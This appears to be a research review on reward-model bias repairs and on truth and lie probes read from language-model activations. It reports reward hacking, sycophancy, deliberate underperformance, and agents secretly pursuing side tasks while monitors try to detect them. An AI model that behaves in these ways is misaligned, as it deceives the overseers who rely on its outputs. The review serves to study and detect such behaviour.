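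There is some evidence of such correlations. Models tend to write longer, more hedged replies when they are unsure, and reward models tend to give higher scores to replies that state higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and posts. A penalty on length could therefore favour flattery. But when the same models separately gave a two-way verdict on who was at fault, siding with the poster had no reliable association with the length of the reply.

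### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing a policy trained with the original reward to one trained with the corrected reward. In the table, "true quality" means the reward that developers would use if they could measure it perfectly.

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
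| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can have two causes. The developer may have subtracted too much, in which case subtracting only part of the length term gives a better policy than subtracting none. Or length may have carried real information about quality, in which case no partial correction helps. Developers can tell these cases apart by training with several fractions of the correction and measuring quality each time.

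In the right-hand column, a change in either direction counts as a side effect. A repair that shortened replies and also reduced overconfidence would therefore have a side effect, although most developers would welcome it. The outcome can also depend on the audit distribution, since a length weight estimated from human judgements may differ from one estimated from a judge model's judgements.

### Training with a length penalty

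To test whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. They scored replies with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in a reply. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran each setting with four random seeds. They trained with GRPO, which samples a group of replies to each prompt (four here) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

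They then asked each trained model 1,000 open-ended questions from TriviaQA and had it state the probability that its answer was right. The AUROC in the table is the chance that the model states a higher probability for a random correct answer than for a random wrong one. Brackets show 95% intervals.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
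| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% (53–58) | 52% (47–57) | 41% (29–52) |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% (78–82) | 82% (80–83) | 84% (82–85) |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The heavier penalty shortened replies as intended, but the model also became less accurate on open questions and slightly more confident. Training without a penalty did not have these effects, so the penalty caused them. A developer who checked only reply length and MMLU would have seen nothing wrong. The model's tendency to abandon an answer when a user questioned it, a common measure of sycophancy, did not change consistently.

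The evidence that removing the length preference caused harm is stronger than the evidence that confidence took the place of length. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened from 24 to 43 points, and lower accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points. Lamparth and colleagues did not directly test whether the reward for confident replies caused the change, and they did not count refusals to answer. They suggest regressing reward on stated confidence among replies to the same prompt, with length held fixed, which would help settle the question. The reward model has other weaknesses to exploit. In a separate audit by Wang and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, it gave higher scores to replies with triple spaces between words and to replies with an invented quotation from a named official.

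The experiment is also a harsher test than it needs to be. Without a penalty, training lengthened replies by only 12 tokens, so there was little length preference to remove. A λ of 4 brought replies back to about their original length, and the loss of accuracy at that setting was small enough to be due to chance. The clear harm appeared at λ = 8, which made replies shorter than before training. Lamparth and colleagues think the changes at λ = 4 are real but too small to establish with four seeds. Alternatively, the harm may come from rewarding brevity, and cancelling a preference for length might do little damage.

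### Why a fixed set of replies cannot settle the matter

Lamparth and colleagues base their wider argument on a theorem about all scores that depend only on the audit distribution, including ranking accuracy, win rates and the correlation between length and reward. The theorem states that there are four reference policies for which all such scores are identical, yet training with the same corrected reward has a different outcome for each: success, success with a side effect, harmful substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the evaluator can see the true quality of every reply in the audit set.

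The proof describes each reply by three numbers, which we can call length, confidence and correctness. True quality is correctness alone. The reward model adds all three, and the correction removes length. None of this involves the reference policy, so changing that policy cannot change any score on the audit set.

Removing a length preference changes the result of training. If the reference policy's replies follow a normal distribution in which each feature has variance 1, removing length from the reward changes average confidence by −1/β times the correlation between length and confidence. Average correctness changes by −1/β times the correlation between length and correctness. With β at 1, four choices of these correlations give the four outcomes.

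| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with correctness | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The full proof cuts off extreme values to keep the rewards bounded. Confidence falls in the two middle rows, so they are odd examples of one bias replacing another. Changing 0.5 to −0.5 in the left-hand column makes confidence rise by the same amount, and the proof still works.

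The theorem applies only when the audit distribution differs from the distribution of the reference policy's own replies, as it usually does for public benchmarks. If the audit set consists of samples from the reference policy and the evaluator knows β, the evaluator can weight each reply by exp(R/β) to estimate what training would produce. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours replies that the reference policy rarely writes, because the sample contains few of them.

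The theorem also proves only that bad cases exist, not how common they are. Audit scores do partly predict the results of training. Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of error and optimised policies against each. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 when the reward model picked the best of several replies and 0.61 when it trained the policy. A good audit score therefore makes a good policy more likely but doesn't prove that a repair worked.

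### What evidence would be enough

A companion theorem states that an evaluator can identify the outcome by examining the policies themselves. The evaluator trains one policy with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, then compares their replies on true quality and on the average level of every unwanted feature. The proof is short because these averages define the six outcomes.

The assumptions are harder to meet because the evaluator needs a measure of true quality and a complete list of unwanted features. Each feature must also be able to vary while the others stay fixed. Some simple counts can't, since a five-word reply has little room for exclamation marks. Averages can also hide changes. If confidence rises on hard questions and falls on easy ones, its average may not change. In practice, a clean result means only that none of the measured features changed.

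Lamparth and colleagues recommend a smaller version of this test. Developers would take at least two unrelated reference policies and, for each, either do a short training run or have the reward model pick the best of many replies. Alongside accuracy, they would report changes in length, confidence and sycophancy, and the standard deviation of the reward before and after the repair. This takes far more compute than scoring a fixed set of replies, but much less than a full training run.

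In their retest of two published repairs, the effect of the length correction by Huang and colleagues depended on which replies were compared. After the correction, the four newer reward models favoured shorter replies to the same AlpacaEval prompt but longer replies to the same GSM8K problem. The accuracy of the maths solutions selected with AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The repair by Fein and colleagues did better overall, although it worsened AllenAI-Llama-8B's AlpacaEval selections, as noted above.

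### Thirty published repairs

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on repairing biases in preference training and found none with enough evidence to certify success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the retest just described. Twelve others reported better policies but did not track enough unwanted features to rule out a side effect. The remaining thirteen did not measure how the repair itself affected the quality of a trained policy. Among these, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* targets several complex biases at once, but its evidence does not separate the removal of bias from a general improvement on later tasks.

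Some of the evidence for failure is disputed. Park and colleagues (2024) added a length penalty to a method that trains directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. In one setting, the share of the model's summaries that a judge preferred to those in the dataset fell from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues described the difference as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant. Each setting had only one training run, so neither group can tell how much of the fall is due to variation between runs.

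A lack of evidence that removing a length preference works does not show that it fails, and several of the twelve studies reported large gains. Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on extra pairs designed to separate length from content. The resulting policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 19% to 37%, and its replies became shorter. Zhao and colleagues (2026) found higher length-controlled win rates in all seven settings they tested. These results count against the idea that removing a length preference usually makes a policy worse. They do not rule out overconfidence, because no study in the survey measured the trained policy's confidence, and a judge model that gives confident answers higher scores would count overconfidence as an improvement.

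### How far the result carries

The formula for the best policy does not depend on model size, so the argument about correlated features applies to models of any size, to the extent that training reaches that optimum. The measured harm is much less general, because it comes from one small model, one reward model and one set of prompts, with 600 training steps and replies of at most 256 tokens. A larger model might keep its factual accuracy under the same penalty, or length and confidence might be correlated differently in its replies.

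Results on somewhat larger models suggest that the side effect varies. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of penalty to three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. The policy's win rate still declined late in training, and they traced the remaining problem to excessive refusals, which are closer to too much caution than to too much confidence. They supported this with examples but did not compare refusal rates with those of an unpenalised policy.

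Such shifts also occur with biases other than length. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that penalising detectable ways of cheating a reward led policies to cheat at a high rate in ways the detector missed.

One response is to keep correcting the reward while the policy trains. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that detects new unwanted behaviours during training and penalises them. In clinical counselling and creative writing, it allowed longer training and produced better replies than the reward model alone. Retraining the reward model on the discovered behaviours did not prevent reward hacking, and its accuracy on a fixed test set hardly changed (78.5% before and 78.6% after). The penalties can respond only to behaviours that have already appeared, so new ones can still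 emerge.

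## The layer at which a truth probe is read

Benchmarks, judge models and reward models all score a model's text. A truth probe reads the model's activations instead, so it might show that a model represents a statement as false while asserting it. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-layer toy model to show how training could produce such a signal. If true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, telling true from false helps the model predict the next word.

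### How a linear probe is made

To make a linear probe, a researcher collects true and false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and runs each through the model. For each statement the researcher records h, the activations at one layer and one token. In Llama-3.1-8B, h is a list of 4,096 numbers. The probe turns this list into a score:

score = w · (h − μ),

where μ is the average of h over the training statements and w gives each activation a weight. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction. Logistic regression chooses w so that 1/(1 + exp(−score)) is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. A simpler method is to take the difference-of-means direction between true and false statements, as Fein and colleagues did for long and short replies. Finally, the researcher sets a threshold, often zero,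 above which the probe calls a statement true.

Training and reading a truth probe both involve invariance assumptions. Researchers who train on one kind of statement assume that other kinds separate along the same direction. Those who read one layer and one token assume that the verdicts would be the same elsewhere in the model. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) explains why researchers usually choose the last token and a fairly late layer. Only the last token can reflect the whole sentence, because each word can draw only on the words before it. Early layers probably deal with grammar and word meaning before the model can assess truth. This is a plausible reason to avoid the earliest layers, but it does not identify which later layer to use.

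A probe's threshold can fail even when its direction still works. Suppose true statements score 1 and false ones −1 in training, but in a new setting they score 4 and 2. The direction still separates them perfectly, so the AUROC is 1, but a probe with its threshold at zero classifies them all as true. Most of the studies below report AUROC, which shows whether a direction transfers but not whether a detector with a fixed threshold would work.

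### Negated statements

Levinstein and Herrmann tested an earlier design by Azaria and Mitchell, which uses small neural networks as probes instead of linear classifiers. The probes read layer 52, layer 56 and the last of LLaMA-30b's 60 layers. Probes trained on other topics classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts correctly. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in general.

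One possibility is that the probe detects association instead of truth. According to a comment on *How well do truth probes generalise*, a model may represent "Beijing" and "China" as closely associated, which is enough to separate true from false in simple statements about cities. But "The city of Beijing is not in China" contains the same association and is false, so a probe that detects association would classify it as true.

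*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains the failure with two directions. The general truth direction, t_G, separates true statements from false ones, whether or not they contain "not". The polarity direction, t_P, also separates true from false, but the sides are swapped for negated statements, so "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" fall on the same side.

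A simplified model shows what this does to a probe. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activations lie at a·t along t_G and at b·t·p along t_P, with the two directions at right angles. Subtracting the average false affirmative statement from the average true one gives a probe with weights proportional to a and b. Up to a constant factor, its score for any statement is

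a²t + b²tp.

For negated statements this becomes (a² − b²)t. The probe works on them if a is larger than b, performs at chance if the two are equal, and swaps true and false if b is larger.

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier that learns the two directions separately from affirmative and negated statements. According to the summary of *Truth is Universal*, it classified 94% of simple statements correctly. In 52 realistic scenarios in which the model produced the lie, the classifier reached 95%, compared with 79% for logistic regression. Bürger and colleagues call the two-dimensional pattern universal because it appeared in several Llama and Gemma models, but they examined only one layer per model (layer 12 for Llama-3-8B).

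### Nine tasks and a probe at every layer

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of four models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2b and Gemma-2-9b). Their nine tasks differ in how many steps it takes to check a statement.

| Task | Example |
|---|---|
| Plain fact | Paris is in France |
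| Negated fact | Paris is not in Australia |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly two of these are in France: Paris, Marseille |
| Counting, five cities | The same, with a longer list |
| Double counting, six cities | Two of these are in Germany and one in Greece |
| Arithmetic, one operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Arithmetic, two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
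| Arithmetic, three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

Each task had 1,000 to 2,000 statements, half of them true. Wrong arithmetic answers were off by at most 10, so that the errors would not be obvious. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on 70% of the statements and tested them on the rest. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers.

From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain facts were nearly perfect on new plain facts. On negated facts, the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they gave almost every false statement a higher score than almost every true one. In the middle layers, these probes worked on both plain and negated facts. A researcher who tested only on plain facts would have had no reason to prefer layer 16 to layer 7.

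Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation between true and false statements each of the two directions explains. At layer 7, t_P explains about 38% and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, they explain about 33% each. By layer 16, t_G explains more than t_P, whose share is falling. If we take the shares of t_P and t_G as b² and a² in the formula above, the probe classifies negated statements backwards at layer 7 and is at the crossover at layer 12. The match is only approximate because the real probes use logistic regression and the real directions may not be at right angles.

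Bürger and colleagues' explanation of the negation failure therefore holds up, but the balance they found at layer 12 is part of a transition within the model. Poulis and colleagues' description of the early probes as capturing sentence polarity is slightly misleading, because a probe that detected only the word "not" could not separate true affirmative statements from false ones. t_P tracks something closer to whether the city and the country belong together, ignoring the "not".

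### Arithmetic and counting

Truth directions for arithmetic appear in much later layers. At layer 12, a probe trained on one-operation sums has an AUROC of only about 0.65 on new sums, but probes in later layers do well. A researcher who chose layer 12 because it suits facts might wrongly conclude that the model does not represent whether a sum is correct. Researchers often choose the layer where the average true and false activations are furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Poulis and colleagues found that this relative separation peaks at different layers for different tasks.

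For some tasks, no layer works well. Probes are nearly perfect when the task is counting over two cities, where the model can check each city separately, as it would for two joined facts. Performance already drops with three cities, and with five the best probes reach an AUROC of about 0.8. A probe trained on the two-city task scores 0.57 on five cities. Probes trained on one-operation sums also do much worse on sums with two operations, and worse again with three.

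These results do not show that the probes missed answers the models had. Poulis and colleagues did not compare the probes with the models' own answers, so the models themselves may have failed at the harder tasks. The harder statements are also longer, which could affect the activations at the last token.

### Instructions and token position

Poulis and colleagues also placed "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it. For plain, negated and joined facts, the resulting truth directions were almost at right angles to the original ones. Probes trained without the question often did worse when it was present. Their performance dropped sharply on plain and negated facts, but only at certain layers, while on counting tasks it dropped substantially across the layers.

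The question about correctness also helped some probes generalize. A probe trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly to facts without the question, but its average AUROC on plain, negated and joined facts was 0.96 when the question was included. Irrelevant opening sentences did not produce this improvement, so it depends on asking about correctness. In the Gemma models, the improvement appeared mainly for probes trained on counting.

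Much of the change in direction may come from the token position at which the probe is read rather than from the question. Adding "Answer:" moves that position past the end of the statement. When Poulis and colleagues kept the question but removed "Answer:", so that the probe was read at the statement's full stop, the directions were again close to the original ones. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference, so the directions seem to change because the model processes more text before the reading, not because of which punctuation mark comes last.

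Position matters more in conversations. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (Ichmoukhamedov and Martens, 2025), probes trained on single statements transferred well to short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly when a few lines of small talk followed the lie. This happened in both Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B, and moving the probe to later layers, up to layer 20, did not solve it. The two-direction classifier of Bürger and colleagues failed in a similar way.

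Ending every conversation with the same request to check it for lies greatly improved transfer from short to long conversations. A request to count letters also helped, though less, so part of the benefit comes from ending every conversation with the same words. Transfer between short formats became slightly worse.

But Ichmoukhamedov and Martens centred the activations separately for each format and topic, which requires a batch of similar conversations. They note that the probe cannot classify a single new conversation without another way to find the centre. Their result therefore supports the probe's direction but does not show how to set its threshold.

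### Is the fault in the model or in the layer?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the negation failure more to the model than to the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5. On Llama-2-7B and its chat version, the probes failed on all six topics. They succeeded on four topics with Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five with Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In the more capable models, the kind of probe made almost no difference.

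Bao and colleagues also checked that the probes were not creating a truth direction themselves. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, probes for one topic had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. However, a success threshold of 0.5 is lenient, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would make a poor lie detector.

The choice of layer could also explain the failures that Bao and colleagues found. They read one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were best separated relative to their spread. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P about equally strong. Mixed results across topics are unsurprising at such a crossover, and the same model might succeed on more topics at layer 16. Model size alone cannot explain the failures, because Poulis and colleagues found good transfer between plain and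 negated facts in the later layers of all four of their models, including Gemma-2-2b, which is much smaller than Llama-2-7B.

The choice of layer cannot explain every failure. Levinstein and Herrmann read the last layers of LLaMA-30b, well past the point where the problem disappears in Llama-3.1-8B, and their probes still did worse than chance. One possible explanation is that LLaMA-30b is a weaker model and never forms a consistent truth direction. Training probes at every layer of all eight of Bao and colleagues' models would help show whether such failures come from the layer or the model.

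Greater capability may not make every kind of lie easier to detect. *Did you lie* compares four lie detectors and finds that they work better on more capable models when a prompt tells the model to lie. Every detector that uses activations does much worse when training has instilled the lie.

### General and specific directions together

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) argues that a probe can also fail to transfer because it found a narrow direction when a more general one was available. The experiments mainly used Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. But they were close to chance (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic answers, in which the model dropped its own answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. A single probe trained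 on all the kinds together did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

Ying and colleagues tested whether the model has several truth directions by training a probe on all the kinds of statement, removing its direction from the activations, and repeating. The first shared direction classified between 85% and 100% of statements correctly, depending on the kind. After they removed the shared directions, new probes still worked on the kind they were trained on but were near chance on the others. The model therefore has both general and specific truth directions, and the training data determine which mixture a probe finds. Similarly, nothing in a training set of only affirmative facts makes a probe separate t_G from t_P.

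The general direction may not represent literal truth. In one dataset, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, and Ying and colleagues label true statements as lies because they violate what the user expects. A probe trained on this dataset had an AUROC of 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth, well below chance. A direction that fits all the datasets has to track what the model is expected to say in context. This makes it useful for detecting dishonesty, which is different from detecting falsehood.

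Their work also gives a reason to be cautious about the near-right angles that Poulis and colleagues report between truth directions. The ordinary angle between two probes explained only 56% of the variation in how well they transferred, while a measure that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary explained 98%. Two probes can be almost at right angles and still agree on most statements, so transfer tests are better evidence than angles.

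### Choosing the layer on varied data

The easiest repair is to choose the layer where probes transfer best between different kinds of statement. Ying and colleagues tested every fifth layer of Llama-3.3-70B this way and chose layer 33. The search requires training a few extra probes, but the finished probe is no slower to use. Adding negated facts to the test would have ruled out layers 4 to 10 in the experiment by Poulis and colleagues. This repair still relies on the assumption that a layer suited to the kinds of statement in the search will also suit a new kind.

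Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, show why a good layer may not be enough. For Llama-3.1-8B, they adopted layer 15, which had given the best transfer in Ying and colleagues' tests. They trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other kinds of deception.

| Test | Probe trained on role-play | Probe trained on the test's own kind |
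|---|---|---|
| Confirming a false account of insider trading | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Reporting on insider trading | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.61 | 0.87 |

Layer 15 contained the information needed for all three tests, but the role-play probe used the wrong direction within it. Yoo and Skapars' remedy restricts the probe to certain parts of the activations, much as the projection repairs do for reward models. With 8 to 15 selected components, a probe trained on role-play reached AUROCs of 0.93 on reporting and 0.83 on underperformance, but selecting those components required labelled examples from the test. When a language model selected them from descriptions of the training data alone, the AUROCs were 0.88 and 0.66.

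Training a probe on more varied data can also improve its direction. Ying and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues in which probes trained on one dataset lost about 25% of their accuracy on others, while probes trained on more than 40 datasets transferred well.

### Reading several layers

A researcher can also combine probes from several layers. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies et al., 2026) uses six layers spread between 30% and 90% of a model's depth. Its simplest method trains a probe at each layer and averages the probes whose training loss is below 0.6. This filter removes layers that cannot separate the training examples, but it would keep layers that separate them for the wrong reason. For example, a probe trained only on plain facts at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B would pass easily, even though it reads negated facts backwards, and would add that error to the average.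 Starting at 30% of the depth avoids most of these layers, and varied training data would raise the training loss at the rest.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' most flexible probe is a small transformer that learns how to combine information across layers and tokens. They trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, where an agent secretly pursues a second task, their best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The extra layers are only one possible reason for this result, since the probes also had more parameters and far more varied data than earlier probes.

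In *Truth as a Trajectory*, Damirchi, Meza De la Jara and colleagues (2026) record how each token's activations change from one layer to the next, through the whole model. They join these changes into one long sequence and train an LSTM, a small neural network that processes sequences in order, to recognise correct answers. A text of 50 tokens in a model with 32 layers gives about 1,600 steps.

They trained this classifier on one set of questions at a time and tested it on the others. With Llama-3.1-8B, its average accuracy on the other sets was 0.8 to 11.7 points higher than that of a linear probe at the middle layer. After training on ARC-Challenge, it averaged 79.3% and the linear probe 70.5%, but this 8.8-point lead shrinks to 4.2 points without the BoolQ test set. The classifier scored 96.9% on BoolQ, which is odd because training on BoolQ itself gave only 85.1%.

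An LSTM is more powerful than a linear probe, which could itself raise the score, so Damirchi and colleagues also tested the LSTM on less input. It scored 70.4%, no better than the linear probe, when it read every token at only the middle layer, and 73.7% when it read every layer at only the last token. Reading several layers helps, and on this training set reading several tokens helps further. After training on ARC-Easy, the LSTM did almost as well reading every layer at only the last token (76.1%) as it did reading the full path (76.3%).

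Using the full path removes the need to choose a layer and token, but the classifier still depends on its training data. One trained on BoolQ scored an average of 53.0% on the other datasets. Using the full path also adds about 16% to the model's running time in the simplest implementation. Damirchi and colleagues tested the method on answers to questions and on toxic text, so their results do not show whether training on affirmative statements would carry over to negated ones.

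Hollinsworth and colleagues instead read their simpler probes at only the last token of the reply, and the others over the last exchange between user and assistant. To bring the relevant information into those tokens, they add a question, such as whether the assistant did anything the user had not asked for. They then score the replies "Yes" and "No" and subtract one score from the other. This cancels any shift that the earlier conversation adds equally to both, which also reduces the threshold problem. But the wording of the question matters. On BashArena, a benchmark with long tasks, less specific questions caused false alarms, so they asked directly about a hidden side task. A developer monitoring a deployed agent would have to choose the question without knowing what the agent might be hiding.

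## Probes trained only on the consistency of a statement and its negation

The truth probes described so far learn from statements that people have labelled true or false. This limits them to questions people can answer, and if people label a misconception as true, the probe may learn what people believe. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels. CCS relies on the fact that if a statement is true with probability p, its negation is true with probability 1 − p. This symmetry is correct, unlike most of the invariance assumptions in earlier sections, but many things other than truth also have it.

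### How CCS works

Burns and colleagues turn each yes/no question into a contrast pair by adding each answer to it. For example, x⁺ might be "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ might be "Are cats mammals? No". They run both texts through the model and record the activations.

The most obvious difference between the two texts is the last word, and a probe that detected only this word would be useless. The normalisation step is meant to prevent this by subtracting the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and doing the same for the "No" texts. Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations, but the method works without this.

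A linear probe then gives each text a number between 0 and 1, p⁺ for x⁺ and p⁻ for x⁻. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left-hand term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe could make this term zero by returning 0.5 for every text, so the loss also includes the right-hand term, the confidence loss, which is small only when at least one of the two numbers is close to 0. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the total loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, it is 0.25.

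After training, the probe sorts the questions into two groups according to whether the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. The loss does not determine which group has the answer "yes". Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the more accurate one, which requires some labels. In principle, statements joined by "and" could show which reading is right, because a joint statement is true only if both parts are. *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (Bashkansky et al., 2023) used this idea to remove the need for labels. Labels remain common in practice, and *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark of methods for detecting false output, uses them to decide which CCS group means "yes".

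### Why it was attractive

A developer who suspects that a model gives false answers can use CCS without relying on those answers or knowing the correct ones. Burns and colleagues tested it on six models and ten datasets. When they excluded one model that had been trained on most of the datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. The models' own answers, adjusted so that each option came up equally often, averaged 67.2%, and a supervised probe averaged 83.7%. CCS was also less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Its accuracy had a standard deviation across prompts of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for the models' adjusted answers.

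One test put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggested that CCS could find a model's knowledge even when its output is wrong. But Burns and colleagues noted that a series of correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may have come from the unfamiliar format rather than from the model imitating errors. Their tests did not include a model that was actively lying.

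### Sixteen answer keys with the same loss

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved two theorems about the CCS loss. The first shows that any yes/no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. Let h(q) be 1 or 0 for each question q, by any rule, and set p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q). The two numbers add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero.

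With four questions there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of answers. The table shows three of them.

| Question | Correct answer | Mentions an animal | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | yes | no |
| Is a spider an insect? | no | yes | no |
| Is Paris in France? | yes | no | yes |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | no | no | no |
| CCS loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other 13 also have a loss of zero, including the set in which every answer is wrong.

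The second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Any probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss. Wherever the probe's answer differs from the chosen one, replacing p⁺ with 1 − p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁻ reverses it. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the sum of each pair differs from 1 by 0.1.

The theorem needs a small correction to the confidence loss. The original loss is low only when one of the values is near 0, so it is lower for the pair 0.1 and 0.8 than for 0.9 and 0.2. Farquhar and colleagues instead use the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.1 for both pairs. They also use this version in their experiments.

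These reversals leave the loss unchanged. They form a group, since reversing the same answers twice restores the original probe, and the orbit of the correct answers under this group contains every possible set of answers. The correct answers have the symmetry that CCS looks for, but so does every other set, so the loss cannot distinguish the correct answers from the rest.

### Which probe training finds

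The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training finds them. The probe must be linear and can use only what the activations contain, but these limits rule out very little for the four questions. After normalisation, the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts have the same average score on any linear probe, so the probe cannot answer "yes" to all four questions or "no" to all four. It can get arbitrarily close to zero loss with any of the other 14 sets of answers, unless the activations happen to be related in some special way. With 4,096 activations, the same is true of several hundred questions.

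A probe fitted to random labels would fail on new questions. A probe that detects a real feature other than truth is a more serious risk, because it would keep working on new questions and appear to have found truth. The feature that training finds depends on the prompts, the model and the probe's random starting weights.

Which feature the probe finds depends partly on how prominent each feature is in the activations. The confidence loss pushes a linear probe's outputs towards 0 or 1, which requires scores far from zero. Such scores are easiest to get along a direction in which the activations vary a lot. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) confirmed this on Llama-2-7B. The confidence loss pulled the probe towards the directions of greatest variation, whereas probes trained on the consistency loss alone had almost no component along them.

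Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* why a feature shared by both texts in a pair, such as an extra word at the end, may not cancel out. Models sometimes have a separate direction for a combination of two features. For example, if half of a set of film reviews end in "banana" and half in "shed", and the contrast pairs add the labels "positive" and "negative", one activation might depend on the combination of the final word and the label.

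| | Label "positive" | Label "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| Review with "banana" | +1 | −1 |
| Review with "shed" | −1 | +1 |

Each column averages to zero, so normalisation changes nothing. The two texts in each pair have opposite values, as CCS requires. A probe that reads this activation is perfectly consistent, and it separates "banana" from "shed".

### Random words and Alice's opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice, using Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. In each experiment, they trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points (seeds). They compared the probes with other methods, including principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most, and k-means, which sorts these differences into two clusters.

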